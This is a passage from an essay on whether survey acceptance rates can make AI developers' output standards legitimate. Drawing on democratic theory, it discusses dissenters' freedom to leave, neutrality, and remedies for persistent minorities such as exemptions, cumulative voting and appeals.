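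Christiano's reason for obeying doesn't apply to a survey either, because it depends on having an equal say in the decision. Raters judge the outputs the developer shows them. They don't choose the question, the 90 percent threshold or the alternatives, and they usually can't discuss the outputs with one another first. Answering the question also doesn't imply agreeing to abide by the result. Even voters may be trying to influence a result without consenting to it.

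Letting people vote on the criterion would help, but they might disagree about how to hold that vote, and a vote on the voting rule would raise the same question. Christiano avoids this regress by treating equality as a fixed limit on what people can decide by vote. A developer could likewise guarantee everyone an equal say and let people choose the threshold within that limit.

Su argues that a fair say also includes a chance to persuade others. People must be free to speak, others must take them seriously, and the discussion must be able to affect how people vote. A survey that collects only yes-or-no judgements meets none of these conditions. If 900 of 1,000 people accept an output, one dissenter who spots a factual error could change all 900 minds in a discussion, but a survey would count only that person's rejection.

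Critics have raised similar objections to the Habermas machine, which drafts shared statements for groups, even though it asks people for their opinions and criticisms. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but warns that an AI "generator of consensus" raises problems about the nature of the agreement and whose moral views it includes. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, never held that deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role.

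Tessler and colleagues point out that wide participation, thorough discussion and political equality often conflict. A survey can reach people who have no time for a long debate, so replacing it with a discussion among a few volunteers might give most people less of a say. But reaching more people doesn't give any of them a way to challenge the result.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't avoid deciding things for other people by making their systems neutral. A moderate answer is also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. The paper still recommends that developers try to approximate neutrality, for example by presenting all reasonable views, but then someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

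Governments aren't fully neutral either, but they can still have legitimate authority if they reach their decisions in the right way. If Fisher and colleagues are right, a developer can't claim its outputs need no such justification, even if 90 percent of people accept them as balanced.

### Can dissenters leave?

All this assumes that an AI developer resembles a government, which is a weak comparison for an ordinary chatbot. Democratic decisions bind every member of a group, whereas a person who dislikes a chatbot's answer about beef is free to ignore it and close the window. So the developer needs no more authority over its users than a newspaper has over its readers, and dissenters have no duty to keep using the product.

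Dissenters' freedom to leave doesn't show that those who stay have consented. David Hume raised the same doubt in 1748 about the idea that people consent to a government by living in its territory. An employee may have to use whichever chatbot the company has bought, and another user may stay because moving years of saved work would be too much trouble. Leaving also doesn't help people affected by someone else's use of the system, such as tenants whose landlord asks it for advice.

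The analogy is much closer when a public agency uses the system. If a welfare office requires claimants to follow a chatbot's instructions before it will pay them, they can't go elsewhere. But any authority behind those instructions comes from the law that created the office, not from the survey. The survey might help the office choose between two chatbots. But if 90 percent of claimants accept the explanations and the rest reject them because they can't understand the language, the office still has to give those who can't an explanation they can use.

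In a competitive market, leaving a system helps a dissenter only if another system is better for them. Suppose there are four chatbots, and each is intolerable to a tenth of the population. If people's reactions to the four are independent, only one person in 10,000 has no tolerable option, but if the same people reject all four, one in ten has none. Independence is a risky assumption because commercial systems share errors, as described earlier.

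Fisher and colleagues suggest that a market of systems with different biases could be approximately neutral overall, even if no single system is. But no developer is responsible for providing that variety. Each can correctly report that 90 percent of people accept its outputs and that its users are free to leave, even when a tenth of the population has no acceptable system to switch to. A regulator could require more variety, but it would then be deciding for everyone and would need its own legitimacy.

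### What could dissenters be offered?

Some matters could be exempt from the acceptance test. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that no majority should be able to override individual liberties or the democratic process itself. By analogy, no acceptance rate would justify giving a minority the wrong date for an election or closing the channel through which people complain. It is hard to decide how far the exemptions should extend. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that people will always dispute which rights need protection, and they criticize the US Supreme Court for striking down laws on child labour and working hours in the early twentieth century. Exemptions also wouldn't help a bloc whose members reject ordinary answers about food or religion, because most of those answers violate nobody's rights.

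An opt-out would suit people who object to any answer written by a machine, but it puts them at a disadvantage if the human service has a three-month queue. It also can't help with outputs that everyone has to share.

Dissenters could have a say in the criterion through seats on a board that sets it. Guinier recommends cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give them all to one candidate. With ten seats and 1,000 voters, a bloc of 100 can give one candidate 1,000 votes. The other 900 people have 9,000 votes, which is only 900 for each of ten candidates, so the bloc can always win one seat. Its representative might then lose every vote on the board by nine to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that minorities in legislatures can likewise have seats and still be constantly defeated.

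Appeals would let people challenge particular outputs. Zaghouani proposes a system for statements that AI writes on behalf of a group, in which each participant can challenge up to three passages per round for misrepresenting what they said. People from underrepresented groups get extra challenges, according to the formula

$$3+2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the group's share of the representation. For a group with a tenth, this gives 4.8 challenges per person. Humans must also approve the final statement and can veto it. Appeals of this kind can correct a statement that misreports someone's view, but they offer little to a person whose view the statement reports accurately and then rejects. A veto for each participant would solve that, but it would bring back the problem with unanimity.

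A developer or agency could also publish how many people reject most outputs and explain why it keeps those outputs. This would partly serve the purpose of Su's main proposal, that the state should publicly justify its decisions to persistent minorities. She argues that these minorities often can't tell at present whether anyone has considered their views. But publishing the figure doesn't change the outputs, and a bloc could receive a careful explanation every year and still keep losing. Su thinks having a voice matters more than winning, while Christiano, as she describes his position, thinks a persistent minority must also get its way some of the time.
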